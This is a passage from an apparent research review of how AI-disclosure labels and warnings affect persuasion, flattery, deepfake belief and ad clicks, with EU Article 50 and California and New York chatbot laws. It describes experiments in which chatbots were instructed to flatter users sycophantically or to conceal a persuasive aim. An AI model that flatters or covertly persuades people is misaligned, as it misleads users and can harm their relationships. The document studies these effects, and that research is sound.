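A smaller shift also doesn't mean that people became better at judging the arguments. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so the notice mainly reduced the influence of true statements. Discounting true but selective facts can be reasonable, but the researchers did not vary the strength or truth of the arguments, so it is unclear whether people discounted the weak ones in particular or discounted everything by half.

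### Why announcing persuasion had less effect on conspiracy beliefs

The Overt version of the conspiracy experiment also told people that the AI would try to change their minds. It still reduced belief by 9.1 points, not significantly less than the baseline reduction of 10.9. This appears at first to contradict the result for intent disclosure.

Part of the answer is statistical. If the Overt notice had cut persuasion by 52%, as the intent notice did, the loss would have been about 5.7 points, slightly less than the study could reliably detect. Costello and colleagues' statistical model gives a 95% probability that the notice's effect was between a loss of 6.1 points and a gain of 2.5, a range that just includes a 5.7-point loss. But it also gives a probability of at least 97% that the Overt version kept at least half of the baseline effect. The data are quite compatible with losing a quarter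 or a third of that effect, but a loss as large as the one from intent disclosure is unlikely.

The notices also differed in content. The Overt notice was one sentence added to a paragraph of instructions. That paragraph described the conversation as research on how humans and AI discuss complicated topics, then called the AI "neutral and non-judgmental", which reassured people about what the added sentence might have led them to question. In the experiment with intent disclosure, all participants read that the chatbot represented a campaign. The intent notice added that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, and a banner kept reminding people that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion.

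People in the conspiracy experiment may also not have needed to be told that the AI was trying to persuade them. They had just explained why they believed a theory, and the AI said in its first reply that the theory was wrong, so the AI's aim was obvious within seconds. A chatbot that offers interesting facts about housing policy is easier to mistake for a neutral source.

Finally, the experiments tested different kinds of belief. Someone who learns that an AI is arguing for a policy has good reason to wonder about the evidence on the other side, because most policies have drawbacks as well as benefits. That suspicion is a weaker reason to doubt an answer to a specific factual claim. If a person thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave, the fact that a horizontal rod held it out is a good answer whatever the AI's motive. Disclosing the AI's intent would therefore be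 more useful on questions of policy and values, but no experiment has yet used the same notice on both kinds of belief.

A third experiment supports the idea that specific doubts about a source matter more than knowing that it is an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. All of them knew they were talking to ChatGPT. Before the conversation, some read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also described political donations or statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed him with a leading politician from that party.

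The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%), and a milder one reduced it by 23%. Both had a significantly larger effect than a general notice that AI systems may be biased. As with intent disclosure, people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. They also rated the AI as less persuasive and trusted it less, so here their ratings and beliefs moved in the same direction.

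The warning did not make people more accurate. The AI had instructions to be truthful and to defend the view most academic economists hold, so participants who distrusted it were more likely to keep a misconception. This kind of source effect protects people only if the adviser they are warned about is misleading them.

### Warnings about flattery

The chatbots in these experiments disagreed with people or gave them arguments for a policy. A sycophantic chatbot instead tells users that they were right. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning could protect people from its influence.

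The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone. Researchers instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, whatever had happened. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner that said "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the AI "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth also read that such validation harms people's relationships and well-being.

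The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two warnings about flattery made people see the chatbot as less objective and made them less likely to want to use it again. They lowered trust in its moral qualities by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and both lowered trust in its performance by 0.11. But neither warning significantly changed how far people felt they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or repair the relationship.

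The paper's title claims more than these results support. The researchers decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's sense of being right, the intervals include improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so neither warning about flattery meets that standard. For willingness to repair the relationship, only the longer warning meets it.

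Some of the estimates for trust and influence are also close together. The longer warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being right by 0.09. Only the first effect was significant, but a difference of 0.02 is no evidence that the warning affected the two differently. The contrast is more convincing for willingness to repair the relationship, because the longer warning clearly reduced moral trust but left this willingness almost unchanged (−0.01).

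Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons why a warning might change people's opinion of the chatbot without weakening its influence. Flattery may work through feelings, such as the sense of being understood and cared for, while a warning affects only people's considered judgement of the system. People may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Or a warning may make people think they now understand how the system works, and so feel safer relying on it.

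The experiment did not directly test any of these explanations, but some indirect evidence supports the first. Participants rated how much the chatbot made them feel understood, validated and cared for, and the warnings did not lower these ratings. However, the researchers would have had to vary these feelings to show that they caused the influence. They also did not measure whether people thought themselves immune to flattery, or whether the warnings gave them a false sense of understanding.

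*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports a similar result. Halfway through the session, participants learned that the chatbot had been adapting to hidden measurements of their bodies. They then rated it as less persuasive, but their attitudes shifted as much as before. Because the disclosure always came at the midpoint, tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings.

The flattery experiment may be a case in which people weigh advice by neither its content nor its source. The chatbot would have approved of almost any behaviour, so users could not learn from its approval whether they had behaved well. A user who took the warning seriously should have given that approval little weight. Earlier research found that sycophantic chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict than more balanced chatbots did.

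This experiment doesn't prove the case, because every participant talked to the sycophantic chatbot and nobody rated their own behaviour beforehand. The results therefore can't show how much the flattery influenced these people, or what share of that influence a warning removed. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a sycophantic or a balanced chatbot, with and without a warning. If the two chatbots' influence differed as much with the warning as without it, that would show that people kept following the flattery even after learning why they shouldn't.

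## Stated preferences, choices and behaviour

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave people advice and decided which source it would appear to come from. In daily life, people choose whether to ask a chatbot, a friend or nobody. A source can therefore affect what people end up believing even if it makes no difference to those who receive the advice:

average influence = share who consult the adviser × average shift among those who do

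Suppose two advisers each shift their readers' opinions by 10 points, but 60% of people would consult the first and only 20% the second. Across the whole population, the first adviser shifts opinions by an average of 6 points and the second by 2. Researchers who showed the advice to everyone would find no source effect.

### Choosing an adviser

People's preferences between advisers poorly predict how much the advice will persuade them. Himmelstein and Budescu found this for forecasts about politics and economics. In their second study, they added hybrid advice, which combines human and algorithmic forecasts. Participants said they preferred it on both subjects, but it did not persuade them more.

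Stating a preference for an adviser has no consequences, so later experiments let people act on their preference. In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), participants forecast geopolitical events, chose an adviser, and then decided whether to revise their forecasts. They tended to choose the hybrid adviser when it was available. But they revised their forecasts in much the same way whichever adviser they had chosen, and having the hybrid option did not make them more accurate.

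Equal revisions are weak evidence that the source doesn't matter, because the people who saw an algorithm's advice had asked for it. If everyone gives extra weight to their favourite source, the groups will revise by similar amounts even though the source matters to each person. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) summarises earlier experiments that avoid this problem by not letting people choose the source. Participants revised only about half of their forecasts, regardless of the source, although the advice would have improved their accuracy on average.

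Charging for advice had a clearer effect. In the 2025 experiments, people who had to pay asked more selectively and gained more accuracy when they did ask, perhaps because they saved their requests for questions they found hard. Chatbots are usually free and answer at once, so people may consult them often without thinking especially highly of them.

People may also follow advice they do not rate highly. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, tested the theory that advisers can attract more demand by telling people what they already expect. Advice that matched expectations did not attract more demand, and the match hardly affected what participants thought of the advice's quality. But the advice influenced participants' guesses in a task with money at stake, whatever they believed about its quality.

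### Judging advice and following it

Jin, Yang, Freling and Janakiraman tried to reconcile the conflicting results on AI advice in a meta-analysis, *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, published in the *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing*'s special issue on generative AI. They separated studies of bystanders, who evaluate content without acting on it, from studies of decision-makers, who accept or reject a recommendation. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI content, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* gives the example that people are more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommends it, but rate an AI's plan just as highly if they don't have to act on it.

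This looks like the reverse of what Aydin and Malle found, since their participants approved less of the AI legal adviser but moved just as far towards its advice. However, Aydin and Malle asked people to judge the adviser, while the bystanders in the meta-analysis judged the content. Someone who adopts a health plan also has to live with that decision, unlike someone who changes their mind about a stranger's parole.

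Bystanders and decision-makers may not differ, even if studies find a significant preference in one group and not in the other. Showing that they differ requires testing the difference directly. If the AI and the person wrote different texts, bystanders' ratings can also reflect both who wrote the advice and what it said.

Jin and colleagues also found that the preference for human advice was weaker when a decision felt psychologically distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that a source that works as a simple cue will have more influence when personal relevance is low. In these decisions, the source may instead be a reason in itself, which matters more as the decision becomes more personal. People choosing their own health plan may want an adviser who understands their situation, and the association's summary mentions empathy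 and trust as reasons for preferring a human.

### Better ratings, similar donations

People do not always prefer human advisers. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was an AI or a person. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

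Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the reported test statistics don't rule out a sizeable effect. AI advice could have lowered donations by as much as £10, or a third, compared with no advice. Compared with human advice, it could have lowered them by as much as about £8 or raised them by as much as about £3.

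The AI's better ratings are not a source effect, because the AI and human advisers gave such different advice. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers about 65. It gave more facts and explained its recommendations more often. Of the AI advisers, 87% affirmed what the person was doing or planning, compared with 47% of the human ones. When participants saw an adviser as more agreeable, they also saw that adviser as less manipulative.

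The donations could have been similar even if people followed the advice, because both advisers suggested similar amounts. When they suggested a sum, it averaged £36.70 from the AI and £35.90 from the humans. The AI seems to have adapted its suggestions to the user. When the researchers asked the same model directly how it would split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. A better test would have both advisers use the same words to recommend a sum well above what people planned to give.

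Other experiments with money at stake have given different results. Maier and colleagues cite one by Babin and Chauhan (2026) in which people playing economic games preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it than after receiving AI advice.

### Suspecting that a photograph is fake

Behaviour can also depend on what people believe about a source, which may have little to do with the label they saw. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The article came with either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI-generated image, with or without a line stating the image's origin. Participants could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter, and afterwards said whether they thought the image was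 AI-generated.

| Image | Said it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, credited | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The image and its label made no significant difference to demand for the newsletter. Adena and colleagues call this a precise null, but with about 700 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is around 5 percentage points, so a label could still have reduced sign-ups by about one in seven.

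The gap was much larger when people were compared by what they believed about the image. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 points less likely to ask for the newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. They also considered the site less accurate and less trustworthy. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers randomly assigned the images and labels but not the beliefs. Someone who already distrusted the site, or found the article dull, may have been more likely to call its photograph fake. Participants also answered the question about the image after deciding whether to sign up for the newsletter, so those who had declined may have looked for a reason to justify that choice.

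Among the people in the paper's study who misidentified the image, demand was about 10 points higher in the group shown the AI version. That group thought the image was real, while those shown the photograph thought it was AI-generated. The difference is therefore another form of the same gap between people who believed they had seen a real photograph and people who believed they had not.

Adena and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of belief by using only the changes in belief that random assignment caused. This approach had little chance of working for newsletter demand, and the estimate was too imprecise to be useful. Combining an AI image with a label raised the share of people who thought the image was AI-generated by 10 points more than the two would have done separately. If that belief lowers demand by 10 points, demand would fall by 10% of 10 points, or 1 point, which is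 far too small for this study to detect.

The same method did show that the belief lowered people's opinion of the site. That result is valid only if the labels affected opinion solely by changing what people thought about the image's origin. But a label might also make a site look more honest, or suggest that it cuts corners elsewhere. One participant took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article.

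### Clicks on advertisements

Unlike these experiments, advertising allows researchers to observe people who don't know they are being studied. The best-known figure is a 31.5% fall in clicks after disclosure that AI made an advertisement. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, cites it in its guidance on labelling, according to MediaPost's *IAB: AI Labeling Cuts Clickthroughs By A Third*.

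The 31.5% figure comes from research by Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose, who combined a laboratory experiment with a field study. Their abstract, in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), describes a loss of "up to 31.5%". *The AI Advertising Paradox*, a summary by Ghose's university, NYU Stern, omits "up to".

The fall in clicks reported in The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* is relative to unlabelled advertisements made by people, so both the picture and the label differed. Without a label, the fully AI-generated advertisements attracted up to 19% more clicks than the human ones. If a human advertisement got 100 clicks, an unlabelled AI one got 119, and the same AI one with a label got 68.5, the label would have reduced clicks by 50.5 out of 119, or 42%. This calculation assumes that both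 percentages describe the same advertisements, which may not be true, since the researchers also labelled human advertisements that AI had edited. When the researchers held the images constant, people rated the labelled ones lower, but this comparison measured ratings rather than clicks.

Patil and Rice (2026) also found that disclosure reduced clicks. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that across their eight studies, which used experiments and data from Meta, the click-through rate (the share of people shown an advertisement who click on it) fell by 2.23 percentage points. This is an absolute change, so it can't be compared directly with the 31.5% figure, which is relative. In another large field study, *AI Disguise*, advertisements received 116 million clicks from more than 16 billion views, a rate of about 0.7%. A rate that low can't fall by 2.23 points, so Patil and Rice must have measured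 a setting where clicks were much more common.

People in their studies took disclosure as a sign of low effort and therefore of a poor product. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker when the advertisement emphasised the efficiency of machines. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2025), which combines data from TikTok with six preregistered experiments, also points to effort. Disclosure reduced engagement with posts because people felt less connected to a creator who seemed to have made less effort, not because they thought the content was worse or feared manipulation. A label can therefore change what people watch or share without making them doubt any claim, so a fall in engagement is not evidence that they have become more sceptical.

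Not every test has found a loss. In TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*, the research company MediaScience reports that four kinds of label made viewers more aware that AI had made the video advertisements, without lowering any measure of the advertisements' performance. MediaScience suggests this may be because the advertisements were well made, but the study may instead have been too small to detect a loss.

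Field data also make it hard to separate causes. *AI Disguise* covers more than 7,000 advertisers and finds that AI-generated images attract more clicks than human-made ones only if they do not look like AI. A summary from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) adds that people thought that about 59% of the AI-generated advertisements might be human-made. But nobody randomly assigned images to look artificial. The images that did may also have been garish or badly composed, and people may have avoided them for that reason without wondering who made them. The data include billions of views, which makes the estimate precise but does not show whether people avoided these images because they seemed AI-made or because they were poorly designed.

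The same applies to engagement on TikTok after disclosure began, because creators who disclose their use of AI may differ from those who don't and may post different material. Even a random comparison of two advertisements can mislead if the platform's software shows them to different kinds of people. Clicks measure interest, so they can't show whether people who scrolled past believed the advertisement.

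### Why the average says little about the next study

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from experiments on consumers' responses to AI, with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans, by 0.21 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from −0.29 to −0.14. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new study would probably fall, is much wider, from −1.20 to 0.78.

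The prediction interval is so much wider because it includes the real differences between studies as well as the uncertainty about their average. The true effects have an estimated variance of 0.249, and the standard error of the average is 0.038:

−0.21 ± 1.97 × √(0.249 + 0.038²) = −1.20 to 0.78

More studies would shrink only the second term under the root, and that term is already tiny. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour the AI.

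Part of the variation comes from whether AI was compared with a human expert. The average effect was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not. Since 81% of the results used an expert, the overall average mostly describes how AI compares with experts. The effect also varied by kind of AI, averaging −0.83 for robots, though from only 13 results, and close to −0.2 for both algorithms and AI assistants. People responded less negatively on questions about competence than on questions about feelings, much as Aydin and Malle found with trust.

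Aversion has also shrunk, from −0.42 in studies published in 2015–2019 to −0.12 in those since 2020. The newest of these studies date from 2023, before most people had much experience with chatbots. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) combined 468 results and still found that customers responded less favourably to AI agents on average. In some of the studies it covered, AI replaced people, while in others it was introduced where no AI had been used before.

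*Not all AI is created equal* also reports that aversion is weaker in more realistic studies, but there is little evidence on behaviour. Only 67 of the 440 results measured it. Their average was −0.14, compared with −0.23 for the rest, and the difference was not significant. The 21 results from the field averaged −0.25, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, a range that includes both no aversion and aversion more than twice the overall average.

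## Disclosure laws and what labels can achieve

Since August 2026, companies in the European Union have had to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and some US states have similar rules for companion chatbots. These laws rarely require a company to disclose what it has told its AI to achieve. But in the live-chat experiment that compared disclosing the AI's identity with disclosing its intent, only disclosing intent reduced persuasion.

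### What the EU requires

Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The article divides transparency duties between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use one professionally.

| Paragraph | Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider | Inform people that they are interacting with an AI | Cases where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |
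| 2 | Provider | Put machine-readable marks on generated audio, images, video and text | Standard editing and minor changes to a user's material |
| 3 | Deployer | Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Lawful use against crime |
| 4 | Deployer | Label deepfakes | Lawful use against crime; a lighter duty for art, satire and fiction |
| 4 | Deployer | Label generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Text that has had human review or editorial control and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

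Paragraphs 1 and 2 also have exceptions for law enforcement. Under paragraph 5, the information must be clear and reach people no later than their first contact with the system or content. Paragraph 6 leaves other legal duties in place, and paragraph 7 requires the European Commission to encourage codes of practice.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the scope of the exceptions. Companies should interpret "obvious" narrowly. A private individual who posts a deepfake on social media has no duty to label it, unless they regularly earn money that way. Human review requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text, so spell-checking does not count.

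The exception for reviewed text could cover a good deal of political persuasion. A campaign group that properly reviewed its AI-written messages and took legal responsibility for them could probably publish them in the EU without an AI label.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, but the other duties applied immediately. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

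The Commission published the final code of practice on 10 June (Commission, *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice*, 2026). The code is voluntary. It covers the marking and labelling of content and offers an optional EU icon in three variants. It does not cover the notice telling users that a chatbot is an AI, so companies can decide how to word and display this notice.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

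California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is talking to an AI. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and to take a break (law firm Sidley's copy of the statute). Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law excludes customer service chatbots and does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test.

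New York has gone further for children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051 on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that the law bans a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for under-18s. According to a summary of the bill by the law firm Fox Rothschild, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, present its output as personal opinions or emotional appeals, or flatter the minor. Companies must also verify users' ages. They must offer a method that does not rely on government identification, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

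A ban on flattery does not depend on teenagers reading a warning and acting on it, which is an advantage because warnings about flattery had little detectable effect on how adults judged their own conflicts. However, someone has to distinguish flattery from encouragement, and the ban does not protect adults.

### Naming the sponsor

The EU already requires more than identity disclosure for political advertising. As *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* explains, Regulation (EU) 2024/900 requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors. If the advertiser uses personal data to target or deliver the advertisement, it must also explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. The regulation does not govern AI chatbots.

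Suppose an association of property developers pays for an AI-written message in favour of looser planning rules. Readers can learn from an AI label that software wrote the message, but they have a better reason to wonder what it leaves out if they see the sponsor's name and know who stands to gain.

### What a label is for

Reducing persuasion is only one reason to require a label. In a European Commission press release (2026), Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, said that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. If so, companies owe them that information even if it changes nobody's opinion, just as food manufacturers owe an ingredients list to shoppers who would buy the product anyway. A null effect on persuasion can't refute this argument for labels. Experiments can only show whether the information reaches people, and a prominent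 label does reach them, since 97.8% of those who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI card and banner remembered the label.

The Commission also gives a practical reason for the notice, which is that it will help people "calibrate their trust". The evidence for this is poor. The AI label in the live-chat experiment left persuasion almost unchanged and had practically no effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. Equivalence tests ruled out effects larger than 5.2 points out of 100 on warmth and 0.4 points on a seven-point scale of manipulation. But nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so they may have adjusted their trust before they saw the label.

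Machine-readable marks are meant to make content traceable. Readers never see them, so persuasion experiments don't measure their value, which depends on whether they survive a screenshot or a rewrite and how often detectors make mistakes. The Act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, and they need only show that AI generated or altered the content. An investigator could therefore use a mark to establish that a video is artificial and still not know who paid for it.

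Accountability requires someone identifiable to answer for the message. The political advertising regulation provides this directly. The exception for reviewed text also does in a way, since it lets a publisher omit the label if someone takes legal responsibility. That may be a reasonable exchange for accountability, but it doesn't tell readers who or what wrote the text. In the live-chat experiment, people who learned of the chatbot's intent considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the AI label alone had neither effect.

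When people have false beliefs about authorship, labels are good at correcting them. Most participants in the policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues believed the label they saw. In the live-chat experiment, there was almost nothing for the label to correct, and the chatbot might even have qualified for Article 50's exception for obvious cases. A better test of the article's chatbot rule would use a chatbot that people mistake for a human, since the vaccine experiment by Ballot and colleagues suggests that correcting this mistake may sometimes reduce influence.

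Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that their results may not apply to social media feeds, where people often don't know who made the content. This is a fair defence of labels, but it is stronger for pictures than for written arguments. Many readers in the policy experiment's unlabelled group didn't know who had written the message either, and adding an AI label still made little difference. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief by the researchers who ran the policy experiment, accepts that labels may improve transparency and recommends studying additional measures, such as media literacy education and limiting the spread of AI-generated content.

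### Warnings that a video is fake

A label should reduce influence most when the content is a deepfake, since a fabricated confession, for example, is no evidence of guilt. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether viewers disregard a video after learning that it is fake.

In their first two experiments, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting to taking a bribe. The researchers had made the deepfake by replacing one actor's face with another's. A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), where 0 meant it was impossible to say.

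The first experiment had 175 participants. Those who had read that the video was a deepfake gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The second, with 275, added a real version of the confession and a generic warning that deepfakes exist:

| Warning | Guilt rating, deepfake | Guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific to this video | 0.62 | 1.29 |

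The control group's average was −0.29, so the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with the specific warning, about 63% less.

The third experiment used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had been seen eating meat. Among British participants, 88% of those who saw it without a warning believed the confession and cited the video as a reason, compared with 56% of those who saw it with a warning.

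In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning said the video was fake, yet they rated Carter's guilt at 0.87, the same as the whole group. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that labelling deepfakes is not enough and that policymakers should consider removing or banning them.

However, the people who "knew" that the video was fake seem to include some who answered only "maybe yes". An unsure viewer can reasonably give a confession some weight. Suppose a viewer would put the chance of Carter's guilt at 40% without the confession and at 95% with a genuine one. If they give the video a 30% chance of being genuine, they should put the chance of his guilt at 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40%, or 56.5%. Some of the remaining influence may therefore reflect doubt about the warning rather than a failure to apply it.

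The scenario was also fictional, so the deepfake was a fake within a made-up story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this may have confused participants about what counted as evidence, although no participant's written explanation suggested that it did.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. People read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably false reduced the politician's perceived guilt, but not to the level among people who had only read about the accident. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and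 the unflattering introduction together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people want a complete account of what happened, and that the fake accusation gave them their only suspect. If so, a warning should work better when it comes with another explanation of the event, which these experiments did not include.

A correction may also change what people believe about a video without changing how they feel about the person in it. The psychology news site PsyPost describes a study in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations, though the damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

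Warnings can also discredit genuine evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the guilt rating was 1.29 when the real confession was wrongly flagged as a deepfake, compared with 2.18 without a warning. A guilty official could benefit from such a mistake, or from falsely calling the video a deepfake himself. The generic warning also lowered the guilt rating for the real video, even though it did not significantly change whether people thought the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against generic warnings for this reason.

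### Whether labels make unlabelled images look real

No platform will label every AI-generated image, and users may assume that an image without a label is genuine. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each saw 12 posts, mostly about politics, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered. In two of the three groups, a random half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each image had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

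Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the images that carried them by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. Among images without a label, perceived authenticity was 0.019 higher in the groups that saw labels on other images, or 0.057 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100).

The spillover is harmful only if it makes people believe fakes. It was 0.024 for real photographs, where more belief is an improvement, and a statistically insignificant 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. The difference between the two was not significant either, so the experiment can't show whether the labels mainly helped people trust real photographs or also made them more likely to believe unlabelled fakes.

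A rough calculation shows how much of the AI content a platform would have to label to come out ahead. Suppose each labelled fake loses 0.091 in perceived authenticity and each unlabelled fake gains the full 0.019. If a platform labels a share *c* of its fakes, the labels reduce average belief in fakes when:

0.091 × c > 0.019 × (1 − c)

This is true once *c* exceeds about 17%. With a spillover of 0.011, the threshold would be about 11%. So even patchy labelling could reduce belief in fakes overall. But the calculation assumes a constant spillover, which could grow if people came to expect labels on everything artificial. The average also treats all fakes as equally harmful, although the people most determined to deceive are the least likely to label their work.

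The participants were young, averaging 31 years old, and confident online. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "human-made" label as a remedy. In an earlier experiment by Pennycook and colleagues with fact-checked headlines, a "verified" label on some headlines countered a similar spillover.

### Requiring companies to disclose intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding an intent notice to the AI label, and their experiment is the best argument for it. But in the experiment, the researchers wrote the notice themselves, it was accurate, and people saw it during a single conversation. None of these conditions would be guaranteed in practice.

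The company that provides a model can easily disclose that its chatbot is an AI, but it may not know what a campaign has told the chatbot to argue. The duty to disclose that would therefore have to fall on the deployer, who writes the instructions. But a deployer that expects an honest notice to halve its influence has a strong incentive to write a vague one. For example, "This assistant shares information about housing" could be true without revealing the position the chatbot will defend.

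*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* calls for disclosures that are "binding and auditable". A regulator could require deployers to quote their instructions, as the experiment did. An auditor could then compare the notice with the real instructions and hold test conversations to see whether the chatbot favours one side. The tests would be needed because a company could train a model to favour a position without writing any instruction to do so.

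Outside inspection of chatbots is plausible. National authorities already enforce Article 50, and Levy reports that California passed a law in September 2026 requiring independent audits of how chatbot developers handle risks to children. Auditing intent would be harder because someone would have to decide when informing people becomes persuading them. The rule would be easiest to apply to political campaigns that build a chatbot to promote one position. A general-purpose assistant has no such position to disclose, and the flattery experiment suggests that a broad warning about its tendencies may have little effect.

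Nobody knows whether the effect would last if people saw the notice repeatedly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to it, much as they click through cookie banners. But the experiment may have understated the effect, because participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, while in real life some would leave as soon as they read the notice. If a notice halved both the number of people who stayed and the average shift among them, the chatbot's total influence would fall by three-quarters. To measure both effects, researchers would have to show the notice over several weeks to people who were free to leave.

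Telling people more about a persuader's methods doesn't always help either. Clark and Lewandowsky cite an experiment by Carrella and colleagues in which warnings had no significant effect on the persuasiveness of political messages targeted at individuals. This is a reason to be cautious about copying the political advertising regulation, which requires advertisers to explain their targeting.

An intent notice also has drawbacks for honest campaigns. A health agency that used a chatbot to give accurate information about vaccines would persuade fewer people and might lose some goodwill. In the live-chat experiment, the notice made people rate the chatbot 5 points colder out of 100 and think less of the campaign's methods. A covert influence operation would ignore the rule and avoid both effects. Its chatbot might even seem more neutral once people expected persuaders to announce themselves,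 although nobody has tested this.

Legislators can also regulate what a chatbot does, as New York has done for minors. A Stanford HAI brief from August 2026 calls for a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of AI agents to address conflicts of interest. Such a duty would protect people who never read a notice, but regulators would need to inspect the systems to enforce it.

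## Experiments on learning whether to trust an adviser

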